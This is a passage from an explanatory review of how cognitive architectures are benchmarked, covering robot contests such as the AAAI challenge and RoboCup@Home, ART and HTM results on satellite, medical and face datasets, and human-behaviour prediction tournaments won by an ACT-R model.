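DIARC interpreted a sentence word by word, keeping every reading that still fitted. In the command "move to the left", the word "move" could mean that Rudy had to go in some direction, go to some place, or move an object. "To" ruled out moving an object, "the" ruled out nothing more, and "left" showed that a direction was meant. If a person said only "look", the system detected that the direction was missing and asked for it. It then waited for an answer of the right type, while remaining ready for a different command.

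Rudy could learn to recognise an object from a single picture. A person held the object up to the camera and named it, and the system stored the distinctive points in the image within seconds. It could later answer questions such as whether one object was to the left of another, even from someone else's point of view. It tracked people by using a laser to find a pair of legs and cameras to find a face.

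Scripts told the robot how to reach its goals. One script for sending data went to a chosen place, checked the signal strength and transmitted. If the signal was too weak, the script failed, and the script that had called it could look for another spot or ask a person what to do. When two goals needed the same motors, the system compared their priorities:

urgency = (time elapsed / time allowed) × (maximum − minimum) + minimum

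priority = (benefit − cost) × urgency

The maximum and minimum are fixed limits on urgency. In an invented example, urgency runs from 0 to 1. An important goal has a benefit minus cost of 8 and is due in 10 minutes, while a minor goal has a benefit minus cost of 3 and is due in 2 minutes. After one minute the important goal has priority 0.8 and the minor one 1.5, so the robot does the minor job first. After four minutes the important goal would have priority 3.2, above the minor one's maximum of 3. The rule lets a robot fit in small errands when it has time to spare.

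These components ran as separate programs on three computers, and each regularly sent a heartbeat signal to the components it was connected to. If the speech recogniser's computer dropped off the network, the missing heartbeat would make the action program stop the motors for safety, and the system could restart speech recognition on another machine. The language, vision and priority mechanisms belong to the architecture, and the scripts and the list of expected sentences are mostly task knowledge. A score for Rudy would reflect both. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that published descriptions of cognitive architectures often don't separate the two, so they credit each architecture in their survey with every ability that any of its systems has shown.

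The team had prepared a joint exploration task. A person would direct Rudy around an area to find the best place for sending data, using signal strengths that only the robot could detect. The team simulated these signals on a map. Meanwhile, Rudy would look for objects it had learned earlier and record their locations. The task would have tested Rudy's understanding, reporting, movement and ability to pursue two goals at once.

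Rudy's base failed completely, leaving the robot with no onboard computer and no drive motors. It could only move its head and answer questions, and the team entered two of the seven categories. Noise in the hall also caused problems. The team made the system match each sound to the closest sentence on its list, which helped it recognize commands but also made it mistake more noise for speech. Object recognition went fairly well, except with plain or distant objects.

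Rudy still won the technical award for understanding language and carrying out actions, a category that included leading people to places and fetching things from those places. Schermerhorn and colleagues do not say how the judges scored it or which entrants it beat. They conclude that taking part successfully "even in the face of these catastrophic failures" is evidence of DIARC's promise.

The evidence is thin. The entry showed that the language and vision parts worked together outside the laboratory, with strangers and noise. Spreading the work over several computers probably helped it survive the loss of one. But the scripts, the handling of competing goals and the use of speech to guide movement are what make DIARC an architecture, and the failure prevented the team from demonstrating them properly. The paper also reports that Spartacus, a robot from another group, could pick out voices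 in conditions too noisy for Rudy. That ability would have mattered at a conference whatever architecture the robot used.

### Why the entries were hard to compare

Attending a conference was far beyond the robots of the time, so the organisers encouraged teams to tackle parts of the problem. Anderson and colleagues say that this made entrants extremely difficult to compare and the tasks undesirable as benchmarks. In 2002 one robot made maps, another relied on a human driver, and a third attempted everything, so they could not be placed on a single scale. Teams that choose their own part of the problem are also likely to choose the part they do best.

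Anderson and colleagues, who attended the events, also describe advantages of open tasks. Teams working on different parts of a problem had more reason to learn from one another than to fight over small differences in score. Under the earlier, fixed tasks, entrants had ended up defending their results against suspicions that they had exploited loopholes or relied on last-minute fixes, as soccer teams later did. With open tasks, the AAAI contest therefore covered a wider range of work but made results harder to compare. This may have made it a better meeting of researchers, but its results could not show whether DIARC was a better architecture than its rivals.

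### RoboCup@Home

RoboCup added its household league, RoboCup@Home, in 2006. The league kept the service tasks but gave every team the same ones. The robots work in a mock apartment, where they may have to find people, fetch objects or obey spoken commands.

*Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and Paulus, 2019) traces how the scoring changed. For the first two years a robot either passed a criterion or failed it, which made performance hard to analyse. In 2008 the organisers split each test into a sequence of goals, so that a robot could earn points for part of a task, and they planned to make the tests harder every third year. The leading teams' scores then fell for several years. A new scheme in 2014 measured individual abilities and had robots repeat tests, to reduce the role of luck. Scores rose in 2016 and dropped again in 2017, when the tests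 got harder.

The scores are percentages of the maximum available, so a lower score doesn't mean the robots got worse. In 2017 the league also split into three divisions. One allows any hardware, while the other two each require a particular robot, Toyota's HSR or SoftBank's Pepper. Experienced teams moved between divisions, and that year's results were among the lowest in the league's history. Requiring one robot removes most differences in hardware, as in the Standard Platform League for soccer, but it also limits every team to what that robot can do. Teams using Pepper, for example, avoided handling objects.

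RoboCup@Home combines a problem benchmark with human judging, so the result does not depend only on points. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026), an outside jury judges the final on originality and presentation, usefulness in everyday life, and the success of the whole demonstration. A polished demonstration can therefore count for a lot in the final.

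Matamoros and colleagues had competed or refereed in RoboCup@Home since 2009, and they drew on rulebooks, videos and the teams' descriptions of their robots. They judged that the robots had improved greatly by 2018 but still depended heavily on the test conditions.

| Ability | What robots could do by 2018 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Moving indoors | Move around safely enough that the rules gave no points for planning a path | Steps, wet floors, rough carpets, lifts and narrow spaces |
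| Finding people | Detect people who were standing, and count groups | Unreliable for people sitting, and poor for people lying down |
| Remembering people | Link a face to a name or an order | Fewer than five people, forgotten after each test |
| Recognising objects | Begin to recognise kinds of object, such as apples of any colour | Objects more than about four metres away, and homes with more than the 25 or so known objects |
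| Handling objects | Open doors, in the case of Toyota's robot | Doors remained a problem for many robots in the open division |

Every team used at least part of ROS, a free set of robot software, and nearly all relied on its standard navigation system. Shared software reduces the attribution problem a little, since two robots with the same navigation program are less likely to differ in navigation. It also means that much of a good score comes from the shared software rather than from the team or its architecture.

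The review's most relevant finding for cognitive architectures is that the robots analysed their camera images one frame at a time and usually discarded results their planners did not need at that moment, so they had to search again for things they had already seen. Matamoros and colleagues recommended that robots keep a model of the scene and connect object recognition with planning. Cognitive architectures are supposed to provide these links, but the tests gave teams little reason to build them, since a robot could forget everyone it had met once a test ended.

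Language understanding was also fairly primitive. Many teams were only beginning to move beyond matching keywords to prepared responses, and fewer than half of the team descriptions mentioned any method for understanding sentences. By 2024 NimbRo, which won the open division that year, was using large language models to interpret commands and plan tasks. A language model supplies general knowledge that Rudy's team had to write by hand, but the robot still has to find objects and pick them up.

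### One architecture in several contests

Most of the robots described so far entered one kind of event, but the Spanish team Gentlebots, from the universities of León and Rey Juan Carlos, used an architecture called BICA first for soccer and later for household tasks. Versions of it ran on Sony's robot dog Aibo, the small humanoid Nao, and the wheeled service robots TIAGo and RB1.

BICA began with components that activate whatever other components they need. For example, a component for chasing a ball would activate one for detecting it. Some components contained finite-state machines, which are sets of situations with rules for moving from one to another. This was enough to play soccer, but too many things could go wrong in household tasks, and a designer had to foresee each problem and program the robot to recover from it and resume the task.

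The team therefore added a planner. A programmer gives it a goal and a list of actions, with the conditions and effects of each. The planner works out a sequence of actions and makes a new one if a condition stops holding. If the battery runs low, the new plan can include a trip to the charger before the rest of the job.

Later the team added a working memory, a graph whose nodes stand for people, places and objects. A link labelled "want to see" between the robot and a person makes the attention system point the camera at that person. Behaviour trees, which video games also use, then replaced many of the state machines.

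This is a good example of contests improving an architecture. The team made each addition to solve a problem it had met in harder tasks, and code written for one robot was later reused on others. The example is less useful as a test of BICA, because the version that did household tasks had a planner that the early soccer version lacked. The team therefore did not show that one fixed set of mechanisms could do both, but it did show that a design could be extended without starting over.

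### Scoring whole tasks and single functions

RoCKIn, an EU-funded competition and one of the contests that shaped BICA, tried to measure a robot and its parts separately. Winfield and Studley explain that its task benchmarks scored a complete robot on a complete job, while its functionality benchmarks scored a single ability, such as recognising objects, in a precisely defined set-up. The European Robotics League adopted the same approach, as did euRathlon, a contest for search-and-rescue robots on land, at sea and in the air.

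An invented example shows why both scores are useful. A robot that has to fetch a cup must understand the request, reach the kitchen, recognise the cup and grasp it. Suppose that separate tests show it succeeding at these steps 90%, 95%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the steps are independent and it gets one try at each, it should bring the cup in

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

of its attempts, or about 48%. A robot that manages only 30% is losing something when the parts work together. Perhaps it stops too far from the table for its arm. One that manages 60% must be recovering from some of its errors, for instance by asking again or trying a second grasp. Recovery of this kind is what an architecture should contribute, and neither benchmark would reveal it alone.

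The comparison depends on single-function tests that resemble the conditions of the full task, which is difficult because the kitchen may be darker than the test bench. A high task score may also come from a good script for fetching cups. An ablation of the planner or the memory, like the one on the ISIS soccer team, would give a more direct answer. Function scores are not a substitute for ablation, but they can be collected from every entrant on the same day, whereas teams seldom volunteer to disable parts of their robots at a competition.

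### Robots outside the contest

Even household leagues prepare their rooms and announce their tasks beforehand. Memmesheimer and colleagues argue that contests need structured, repeatable conditions to be fair, and so don't fully reproduce the conditions robots meet in everyday use. Their study followed three robots from 2023 to 2025: one that cleaned parks, one that cleaned a pedestrian underpass, and a Pepper that helped visitors in a public library. A panel of specialists held a workshop and six on-site evaluations, which moved from controlled conditions to public operation.

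The panel judged how well the robot did its job, how well it dealt with people, whether it was safe, and whether it made economic sense. RoboCup@Home covers the first two fairly well. Safety and economic sense seldom decide a contest, though they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use the robot. GRACE bumped into a judge in 2002 and still won three awards, but the panel's approach requires a safety check.

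Even experts had no ready-made safety test for a public place, so they adapted tests from industry. One industrial standard requires a driverless truck to detect a dark cylinder, lying or standing, that represents a person. Industrial standards also assume healthy adults who have received instruction about the machine, but parks have children in them. Because cleaning robots encounter passers-by who did not ask for their services, the panel also assessed how the robots interacted with people.

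As the settings became more realistic, common measures captured less of what mattered. Guidelines for judging interaction worked best when the panel adapted them to each robot. Memmesheimer and colleagues did not rank the three robots, and they found that the robots' numbers were only partly comparable. They recommend a shared procedure for choosing and recording measures instead of one fixed set. That makes sense for deciding whether a particular robot is ready for a particular library, but a researcher comparing two architectures still faces the difficulty that the open AAAI tasks created.

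## Standard datasets: satellite images, medical records and faces

Standard datasets avoid many of the problems that made robot contests hard to compare, because every system gets the same inputs and no motors fail. A typical dataset is a list of examples with the right answers attached. Researchers train a system on some of the examples and score it on the rest. The datasets that Kotseruba and Tsotsos pair with adaptive resonance theory (ART) and hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) are all of this kind. How informative a score is depends on how the researchers split the data, what they compared their system with, and how many versions they tried.

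### How an ART network sorts its inputs

Stephen Grossberg proposed adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 to explain how a brain learns to recognise patterns while its surroundings keep changing. The theory has since inspired a family of neural networks that learn quickly from one example at a time and need little memory, according to *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019).

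Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991), in *Fuzzy ART*, extended the method from yes-or-no features to features with values between 0 and 1. In this version, a category amounts to a range of values for each feature. The category's width is the sum of the widths of its ranges, and its stretched width is what the width would become if the ranges grew just enough to include the new input. With n features, the network computes two numbers for a category (leaving out a tiny constant in the first):

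choice = (n − stretched width) / (n − current width)

match = (n − stretched width) / n

The network picks the category with the highest choice score and checks whether that category's match to the input reaches a threshold called vigilance. If it does, the network widens the category's ranges to include the input. Otherwise it rules that category out and tries the next best. If no category meets the threshold, the network creates a new one.

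In an invented example, each pixel of a satellite image has two features, its brightness in red and in infrared light. The network has two categories and a vigilance of 0.7. A new pixel has a red value of 0.3 and an infrared value of 0.6.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Red range | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 only |
| Infrared range | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 only |
| Current width | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stretched width | 0.7 | 0.4 |
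| Choice | 1.3 / 1.5 ≈ 0.87 | 1.6 / 2 = 0.80 |
| Match | 1.3 / 2 = 0.65 | 1.6 / 2 = 0.80 |

The network tries A first because A has the higher choice score. But A's match is below 0.7, so the network rejects it and tries B, which passes. B's ranges then become 0.1 to 0.3 for red and 0.4 to 0.6 for infrared. With a vigilance of 0.85, B would have failed too, and the pixel would have started a third category. Higher vigilance therefore produces more, narrower categories.

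So far the network has only grouped similar pixels. A version called ARTMAP also gives each category a label, such as "forest". If B has that label but the pixel is farmland, ARTMAP raises the vigilance just above 0.80, which disqualifies B. The search then continues until the network finds or creates a category labeled "farmland".

Carpenter and Milenova (2000), in *ART Neural Networks for Medical Data Analysis and Fast Distributed Learning*, contrast ART with networks that learn by reducing their errors. If such a network corrects itself fully after every example, each new correction can erase earlier learning, so it has to learn slowly. ART's main advantage is its stability, because a category changes only when an input is already close to it, and one unusual example can't overwrite what the network has already learned.

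### Satellite images

For satellite images, Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey cites *Biased ART* (Carpenter and Gaddam, 2010), which addresses a weakness in fast learning. An ART network attends most to the features on which an input and a category agree, and features that happened to matter early in training can keep distorting its memories. After a wrong prediction, biased ARTMAP shifts attention away from the features it has just relied on. In the pixel example, if the red value had contributed most to the false match with "forest", the search would continue with less weight on red.

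However, the citation is a poor fit because the abstract, which MathWorks hosts along with the code, does not mention satellite images. The only large benchmark it names involves predicting film genres, partly from data released for the Netflix Prize. The abstract reports that biasing improved performance but gives no scores.

Carpenter's laboratory worked on satellite images in other projects. *Self-organizing Hierarchical Knowledge Discovery by an ARTMAP Image Fusion System*, by Carpenter, Martens and Ogas, used remote-sensing images of Boston that the laboratory itself had labelled. The laboratory also used an ARTMAP network to map vegetation in the Cleveland National Forest in California, and compared the network with a standard statistical classifier, an error-correcting neural network and a nearest-neighbour method, which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples.

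The researchers split the forest data well. They trained the network on single pixels but scored it on whole stands of trees at sites outside the training data. Neighbouring pixels look much alike, so if researchers divide the pixels of one scene at random between training and test, a system can score well by matching test pixels to their neighbours in the training set. Such a score is weak evidence of how well the system would map another valley, which is where a forester would want to use it.

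Biased ARTMAP becomes ordinary ARTMAP when the bias is set to zero, so comparing the two isolates the effect of biasing. A gain from biasing is therefore better evidence about that mechanism than a BotPrize rating or a RoboCup place was about any part of a team's entry, although film genres are an unusual domain for testing it.

### Medical records and the "always no" baseline

Carpenter and Milenova used the records of 3,068 patients examined in the emergency departments of six New England hospitals. Each record had 309 variables, of which 32 covered information such as age and symptoms, 199 were raw measurements from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and 78 were summaries of those measurements that doctors had helped design. The system had to predict whether each patient had a heart problem that required a hospital stay, and 15.7% did.

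Carpenter and Milenova report that ARTMAP's predictions compared favourably with those of decision trees and logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted variables. They give no scores and do not explain how they divided the patients between training and test. Accuracy alone, the share of right answers, would not have shown which method was better, because a program that always answers "no" scores well on such data.

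| Dataset | Patients | Share with the condition | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Cleveland heart disease | 303 | 45.9% | 54.1% |
| New England emergency departments | 3,068 | 15.7% | 84.3% |

An accuracy of 80% would be impressive on the Cleveland data but lower than that of the "always no" program on the emergency data. Yet a classifier that was right about 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy in the emergency departments would find about 385 of the 482 patients who needed a hospital bed, with about 517 false alarms, while the "always no" program would send all 482 home. Medical researchers therefore report the two rates separately, as sensitivity (the share of sick people found) and specificity (the share of healthy people cleared).

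The Pima set covers women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or over, who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. An early test trained a program called ADAP on 576 of them and reached 76% sensitivity and specificity on the other 192. Its accuracy was 11 points higher than always predicting no diabetes, a modest gain. With only 192 test cases, the standard error is about 3 points, so a program that scored 79% would not clearly be better.

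Carpenter and Markuzon's *ARTMAP-IC and Medical Diagnosis* (1998) also used the Pima data, along with records on breast cancer, heart disease and gall bladder removal. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, a common problem in medicine. To deal with this, the paper's version of ARTMAP counts the training cases in each category and uses the counts to weigh competing predictions. It performed as well as or better than several other methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

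The counting then hurt performance on the emergency data. Carpenter and Milenova attribute this to the small share of sick patients. The counts probably favoured the categories full of healthy people. The team dropped ARTMAP-IC, assembled another version from features it had developed for other applications, and added a new method for estimating probabilities. Carpenter and Milenova call this experience typical, since an application usually benefits from only some of the model's features.

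Changing the mechanisms to suit each dataset is sensible engineering, but it makes the result weaker evidence for a cognitive architecture. Part of the credit belongs to the researchers, who knew which version to use. Hernández-Orallo similarly credits the team behind Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer, with beating Kasparov at chess.

### Faces and hierarchical temporal memory

The survey's reference for faces is *Application of the computational intelligence network based on Hierarchical Temporal Memory* by Štolc and Bajla (2010), an eight-page conference paper from the Slovak Academy of Sciences. Three years later, the same laboratory published a face test whose data, split and comparison methods are easy to follow. *Recognition of Untrustworthy Face Images in ATM Sessions*, by Škoviera, Valentín and colleagues, describes a system meant to let a cash machine detect customers who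 hide their faces behind a mask, scarf or sunglasses. The system sorted faces into normal and suspicious and did not have to identify anyone.

An HTM network is a pyramid of identical units called nodes. In this case each of the 64 nodes at the bottom saw a patch of 16 by 16 pixels from an image of 128 by 128. A node learns in steps:

- It stores a patch as a new pattern if the patch differs enough from every pattern it already has.
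- It counts how often one stored pattern follows another in a sequence of images.
- It puts patterns that often follow each other into the same group.

When the edge of a nose moves slightly across a patch, the pixels change, but the node groups the patterns together because they come one after another. It passes the group memberships rather than the pixels to the level above, so the network can treat a shifted nose as the same nose. The network does not label the objects, so researchers put an ordinary classifier on top.

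Škoviera and colleagues chose 190 face images and made 21 altered copies of each by rotating, shifting and mirroring it, for a total of 4,180 images. They divided these at random into training and test sets and repeated each experiment 20 times. One of the methods they compared was a nearest-neighbour classifier that worked directly on the pixels. They also ran a harder version with no shifted copies in the training set. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

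| Training images | Nearest neighbour on pixels | HTM with nearest neighbour | HTM with support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all images | 74.9 | 78.7 | 80.6 |
| 50% of all images | 92.6 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| 5%, no shifted copies | 73.3 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| 50%, no shifted copies | 89.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The first two columns are a fair comparison because they use the same final classifier and differ only in the HTM network, which added 2 to 6 points. The highest score, 98.2%, is less informative. It comes from HTM combined with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best boundary between two classes. Škoviera and colleagues did not try that classifier on the pixels alone, so some of the gain may not come from HTM.

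They also conclude that HTM handles shifted faces better, but its tolerance for shifts depended on the classifier used with it. Without shifted copies in training, the plain nearest-neighbour method lost 2.4 points on average over six training sizes, while HTM with nearest neighbour lost 0.7 and HTM with the support vector machine lost 4.0.

The larger problem is that the researchers made the copies before dividing the images into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph ended up in both. With half of the images in training, the chance that none of the other 21 versions of a test image were in the training set is about one in two million. Even with 5% in training, roughly two thirds of the test images had at least one other version there. The system was therefore mostly tested on photographs it had already been trained on in another position. Keeping all 22 versions of a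 photograph in the same set would have fixed this. Keeping all photographs of a person together would have been better still, because a system used with a bank's cameras would mostly encounter people who were not in its training data.

In *Biometric identification using Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, Pal tested whether an HTM network could identify people. The network was given one photograph of each person and had to recognise that person in the other photographs.

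| Dataset | People | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces95 | 72 | 1,440 | 100% |
| Faces96 | 152 | 3,040 | 100% |
| Grimace | 18 | 378 | 100% |

Random guessing would be right about once in 72 tries on the first set, so the network clearly learned something. But Pal reports no results for other methods on these images. If each person's photographs were taken in one sitting, with the same hair, clothes and background, simply comparing pixels might have worked nearly as well. When every score is perfect, the dataset is probably too easy to distinguish good methods from ordinary ones.

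### Tuning to the test

Pal kept the accuracy at 100% by varying the number of edge directions that the filter detects in the images. Two directions were enough on every set except Faces95, where the network scored 99.4% with two, 99.9% with five and 100% with 10. The differences are tiny, but this is a small case of benchmark overfitting. Pal chose the number using the test images, which would not be possible with new faces.

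The risk grows with the number of versions that researchers try. Štolc and Bajla (2010), in *On the Optimum Architecture of the Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory Model*, tested 2,736 configurations of HTM on a standard set of handwritten digits, then compared the results with published scores for conventional classifiers. Suppose, for illustration, that every configuration had a true accuracy of 95% and was tested on 1,000 digits. The standard error would be 0.7 points, and if the configurations' errors were independent, the highest score would be about 97.4% by chance alone. Configurations tested on the same digits tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still exceed the gap between two published methods. The remedy is to hold back a third set of digits until the search is over.

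*Rule Extraction, Fuzzy ARTMAP, and Medical Databases* (1993) shows a different kind of overfitting on the Pima data. Removing the network's low-confidence categories reduced it to about a third of its size and improved its predictions. The discarded categories had presumably fitted peculiarities of individual patients.

The extreme case is the "big switch", a program that returns stored answers. Anyone can download the 768 Pima records with their diagnoses, so a program could look them up and score 100% without being able to diagnose a new patient. Honest researchers don't do this, and properly separating the training and test records prevents it within one experiment. But over the years a whole field can still drift towards designs that suit a familiar test set, as people publish the ones that did well on it and drop the others.

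Familiar datasets are popular for a good reason, though. Štolc and Bajla (2009), in *Image Object Recognition Based on Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory Model*, chose the digits because so many published scores were available for comparison. But choosing datasets for convenience also determines which abilities get tested. Each example in the digit, face and patient-record datasets covers one object or person and comes with the right answer attached. According to the Slovak Academy of Sciences, HTM can't be applied directly to complex scenes with several objects, a limitation that a set of cropped faces would not have revealed. Bajla's group later added a separate step that first picks out the important regions of an image.

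### What the datasets left idle

All three uses tested classification, which is a small part of what either theory claims to explain.

| | Parts the datasets exercised | Parts they left idle |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Choosing a category, the vigilance test, search, learning | Speech, control of movement, attention to objects in a scene, learning while conditions change |
| HTM | Storing patterns, grouping them, recognising a still image | Learning from real sequences, predicting what comes next |

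The mismatch between dataset and architecture is greatest for HTM, because its central idea is learning from the order of events and a photograph has no order. Štolc, Bajla and colleagues (2012), in *Pair-wise Temporal Pooling Method for Rapid Training of the HTM Networks*, explain the usual workaround, which is to move a window across each image in small random steps and treat the views as a sequence. They found a quicker way to sample these views, which raised accuracy by up to 10% in relative terms when training was short.

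*Adaptive resonance theory* presents ART as an account of attention, learning and even consciousness, and ART's builders stress that it can learn from a changing stream of data without forgetting. The datasets also left this ability largely untested, because their records were fixed and divided once into training and test sets. A better experiment would train the network on one hospital's records at a time and check after each whether it still did well on the first hospital's.

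Neither network had to choose an action in any of these tests. Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn that programs built on HTM and other architectures show only some of the abilities described in the theory.

The best defence of these studies is that a cognitive architecture needs components that work. If an ART network could not sort noisy, contradictory patient records, there would be little reason to trust it as a robot's vision or memory. Real data also expose faults that do not appear with tidy examples. Inconsistent patient records led to the counting mechanism of ARTMAP-IC, and data from a hospital population with few sick people later showed where that mechanism fails. Components are also reused in complete systems, as the ART network FALCON was in the BotPrize entry ISC. Good scores on datasets justify trying a component in such a system, where it may still fail for other reasons, such as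 receiving its inputs too late.

### Where this work stands

Satellite-image research has moved on from labelling pixels. The 2026 papers from MVRL, a computer vision laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, include ones on generating artificial satellite images, searching a worldwide image collection, and mapping dead trees across the globe from repeated images. The image generators are diffusion transformers, large neural networks that learn by correcting their errors. ART was presented as an alternative to this kind of learning.

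ART is still available in AdaptiveResonanceLib, a software library that collects many of its variants and cites FALCON among its sources. HTM has been used less for recognition. Maltoni (2011), in *Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, wrote that researchers in the field hardly knew it. Ibrayev, Myrzakhan and colleagues (2017), in *On-chip Face Recognition System Design with Memristive Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, designed a chip that condenses all of a person's training images into one, and reported 83.5% accuracy. That is well below Pal's 100%, but the two tests differed in more than the network, so the scores aren't enough to tell which version of HTM is better.

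## Contests scored on predicting human behaviour

The datasets in the last section came with correct answers, but an architecture meant to explain people needs a different standard. People make mistakes, such as misjudging gambles, and a good model of them makes the same mistakes about as often. Researchers therefore usually test cognitive architectures by comparing their behaviour with laboratory data on people.

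Kotseruba and Tsotsos find four weaknesses in this practice. The human data often amount to a few points on a graph. Modellers don't know exactly what the participants knew beforehand, so they set the model's prior knowledge as they see fit. If the architecture can't see or hear well enough, the modeller converts the stimuli into a form it can use. Each task tests only one aspect of an ability.

A modeller who sets a model's knowledge by hand and adjusts five settings to match six averages will usually succeed, whether or not the mechanism is right. Prediction contests make it much harder to succeed with the wrong mechanism. The organisers collect two sets of human data, publish one for entrants to fit, and score the entries on the other. Contests also reduce selective publication, because the organisers report the scores whoever wins. They do not address the conversion of stimuli into a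 form the model can read, and they do little about narrow tasks.

### The Technion Prediction Tournament

Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth ran such a contest in 2008 with students at the Technion in Haifa. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) gives the full results. Every problem offered a choice between a sure payment and a gamble. In one, a student could take 7.7 shekels for certain or a gamble that paid 8.0 with 92% probability and 0.8 otherwise. The gamble is worth 7.42 on average, a little less than the sure payment.

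There were three separate competitions, which differed in how the students learned about the options.

| Condition | What the students did | Students | Share choosing the gamble above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Read the odds and chose once | 20 | 20% |
| Sampling | Tried both buttons as often as they liked, then chose once | 40 | 55% |
| Repeated | Pressed one of two unmarked buttons 100 times, seeing the payoff each time | 100 | 44% |

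The pattern held across the random problems. Students who read about a rare outcome acted as if it were more likely than it was, and students who learned about it from experience acted as if it were less likely.

The organisers randomly generated 60 problems for the first set of data and another 60 for the second, and different students did each set. They put the first results online with several baseline models of their own. They ran the second sessions in May but did not look at the results until the day after the September deadline. Each entry had to be a program that read the payoffs and odds and returned the predicted share of risky choices, with all its settings fixed in advance. Fourteen teams submitted 23 models. The main prize was co-authorship of the paper.

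The score was the mean squared distance (MSD). For each problem, the organisers took the difference between the predicted and observed shares, squared it, and averaged the squares. In their example, 75% of people take the gamble in one problem and 100% in another. A model that can only name the preferred option has to predict 0% or 100%. Its best attempt is 100% for both problems, which scores

((1 − 0.75)² + (1 − 1)²) / 2 ≈ 0.031.

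A model that can predict 75% scores 0. On the first set of description data, a standard version of prospect theory, the best-known account of risky choice, scored 0.093, while a version that let choices vary by chance scored 0.012.

Even a perfect model would not score 0 on real data, because the choices of 20 people are a noisy sample. The organisers therefore converted each MSD into an "equivalent number of observations" (ENO), the number of people one would have to test to predict a problem as accurately as the model does. The published scores follow

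ENO = S² / (MSD − S²/20),

where S² is the variance between participants and S²/20 is the error that comes from testing only 20 of them.

### The winning ACT-R model

Terrence Stewart, Robert West and Christian Lebiere won the repeated condition with a model that used ACT-R's memory for facts. It stores each experience as a record of the choice, the payoff and the two choices before it. When it has to choose again, it retrieves earlier experiences from the same context. Each has an activation,

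activation = ln(Σ t^−0.5) + noise,

where t is the number of trials since each time the experience occurred, and the sum runs over all those times. Experiences below a threshold drop out. Leaving out the noise, a payoff that occurred only once falls below the winning model's threshold after about 25 trials. The model averages the remaining payoffs for each button, giving far more weight to the active ones, and presses the button with the higher average.

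In this example, the model has pressed the gamble button four times and received 8.0 three times and 0.8 once. The table applies the model's published settings to two possible orders of these payoffs, ignoring noise and context.

| | Bad payoff long ago | Bad payoff just now |
|---|---|---|
| Trials since each 8.0 | 1, 4 and 9 | 4, 9 and 16 |
| Trials since the 0.8 | 16 | 1 |
| Weight given to the 0.8 | 2% | 46% |
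| Average for the gamble | 7.87 | 4.69 |
| Choice | Gamble | Sure 7.7 |

The bad payoff makes up a quarter of the model's experience in both cases, but it has little effect once the memory of it has faded, so the model neglects rare events, as people did. The model also reproduces the "hot stove effect", in which someone who has just had a bad result from an option avoids it and so never learns that it is usually fine.

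| Model in the repeated condition | Adjustable settings | MSD on published data | MSD on withheld data | ENO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline | 4 | 0.0075 | 0.0066 | 47.2 |
| ACT-R (winner) | 2 | 0.0094 | 0.0075 | 32.5 |
| Two-stage sampler (runner-up) | 7 | 0.0065 | 0.0084 | 24.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with inertia (third) | 4 | 0.0080 | 0.0084 | 24.7 |

The runner-up fitted the published data best and the ACT-R model fitted them worst. A journal article reporting only the fit would have ranked the models in the wrong order, which is a strong argument for withholding data.

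The margin of victory was small. The ACT-R model typically missed the observed share by 8.7 percentage points (the square root of its MSD), and the runner-up by 9.2. Their MSDs differed by 0.0009, but if the errors were roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of each MSD over 60 problems would be about 0.0014. The organisers' baseline also had an MSD 0.0009 lower than the ACT-R model's, so the ranking of these three could easily change with another 60 problems.

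The result is more informative about the architecture than most contest wins are. The team used ACT-R's usual decay rate, and the two settings it fitted ended up close to the defaults. A default ACT-R model with no fitting would have made nearly the same predictions, so the team had added little task knowledge apart from the record of the last two choices. However, the problems used only ACT-R's memory and left most of the architecture unused, much as the photographs did with HTM.

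The contest did not test breadth either. The withheld problems came from the same random procedure as the others. The organisers' best model for described gambles did worse on both kinds of experienced gamble than a program that always predicted 50%. No team entered variations of one model in all three conditions, though an architecture meant to support many tasks would be the obvious choice for doing so. Of the three winning models, only the one in the sampling condition beat the organisers' best baseline. Erev and colleagues optimistically suggest that the baselines were strong because they built on earlier quantitative research.

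The models predicted choices far better than intuition did, at least for described gambles. The organisers paid 32 Harvard students to predict the choices as accurately as they could, and the students' mean squared deviation was about nine times that of the winning model. A 2018 competition kept the format and added ambiguous odds and gambles with up to ten outcomes. *All raw data for CPC18* contains its 694,500 choices.

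### The Dynamic Stocks and Flows challenge

Lebiere also helped to organise a 2009 contest on a task that unfolds over time. *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI* (Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick, 2010) describes the task, which uses a simulated water tank. Water flows in from outside, and in each of 100 periods a person decides how much to add or remove to keep the level at a target. The task is simple to state, but people find it surprisingly hard.

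Entrants received data from people who had faced a steadily rising or falling inflow. The organisers then ran the models in five undisclosed conditions. In three, the inflow followed a repeating pattern such as 1, 5, 1, 5, once with random noise added. In the other two, a person's decision took effect only two or three periods later. This was a harder test than new gambles generated by the same procedure, since a model tuned to a smooth inflow had to cope with alternation and delay.

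In each of the five conditions, the organisers ranked the nine entries once by the size of the error and once by the correlation between the model's record and the human one. They then added up each entry's ten ranks.

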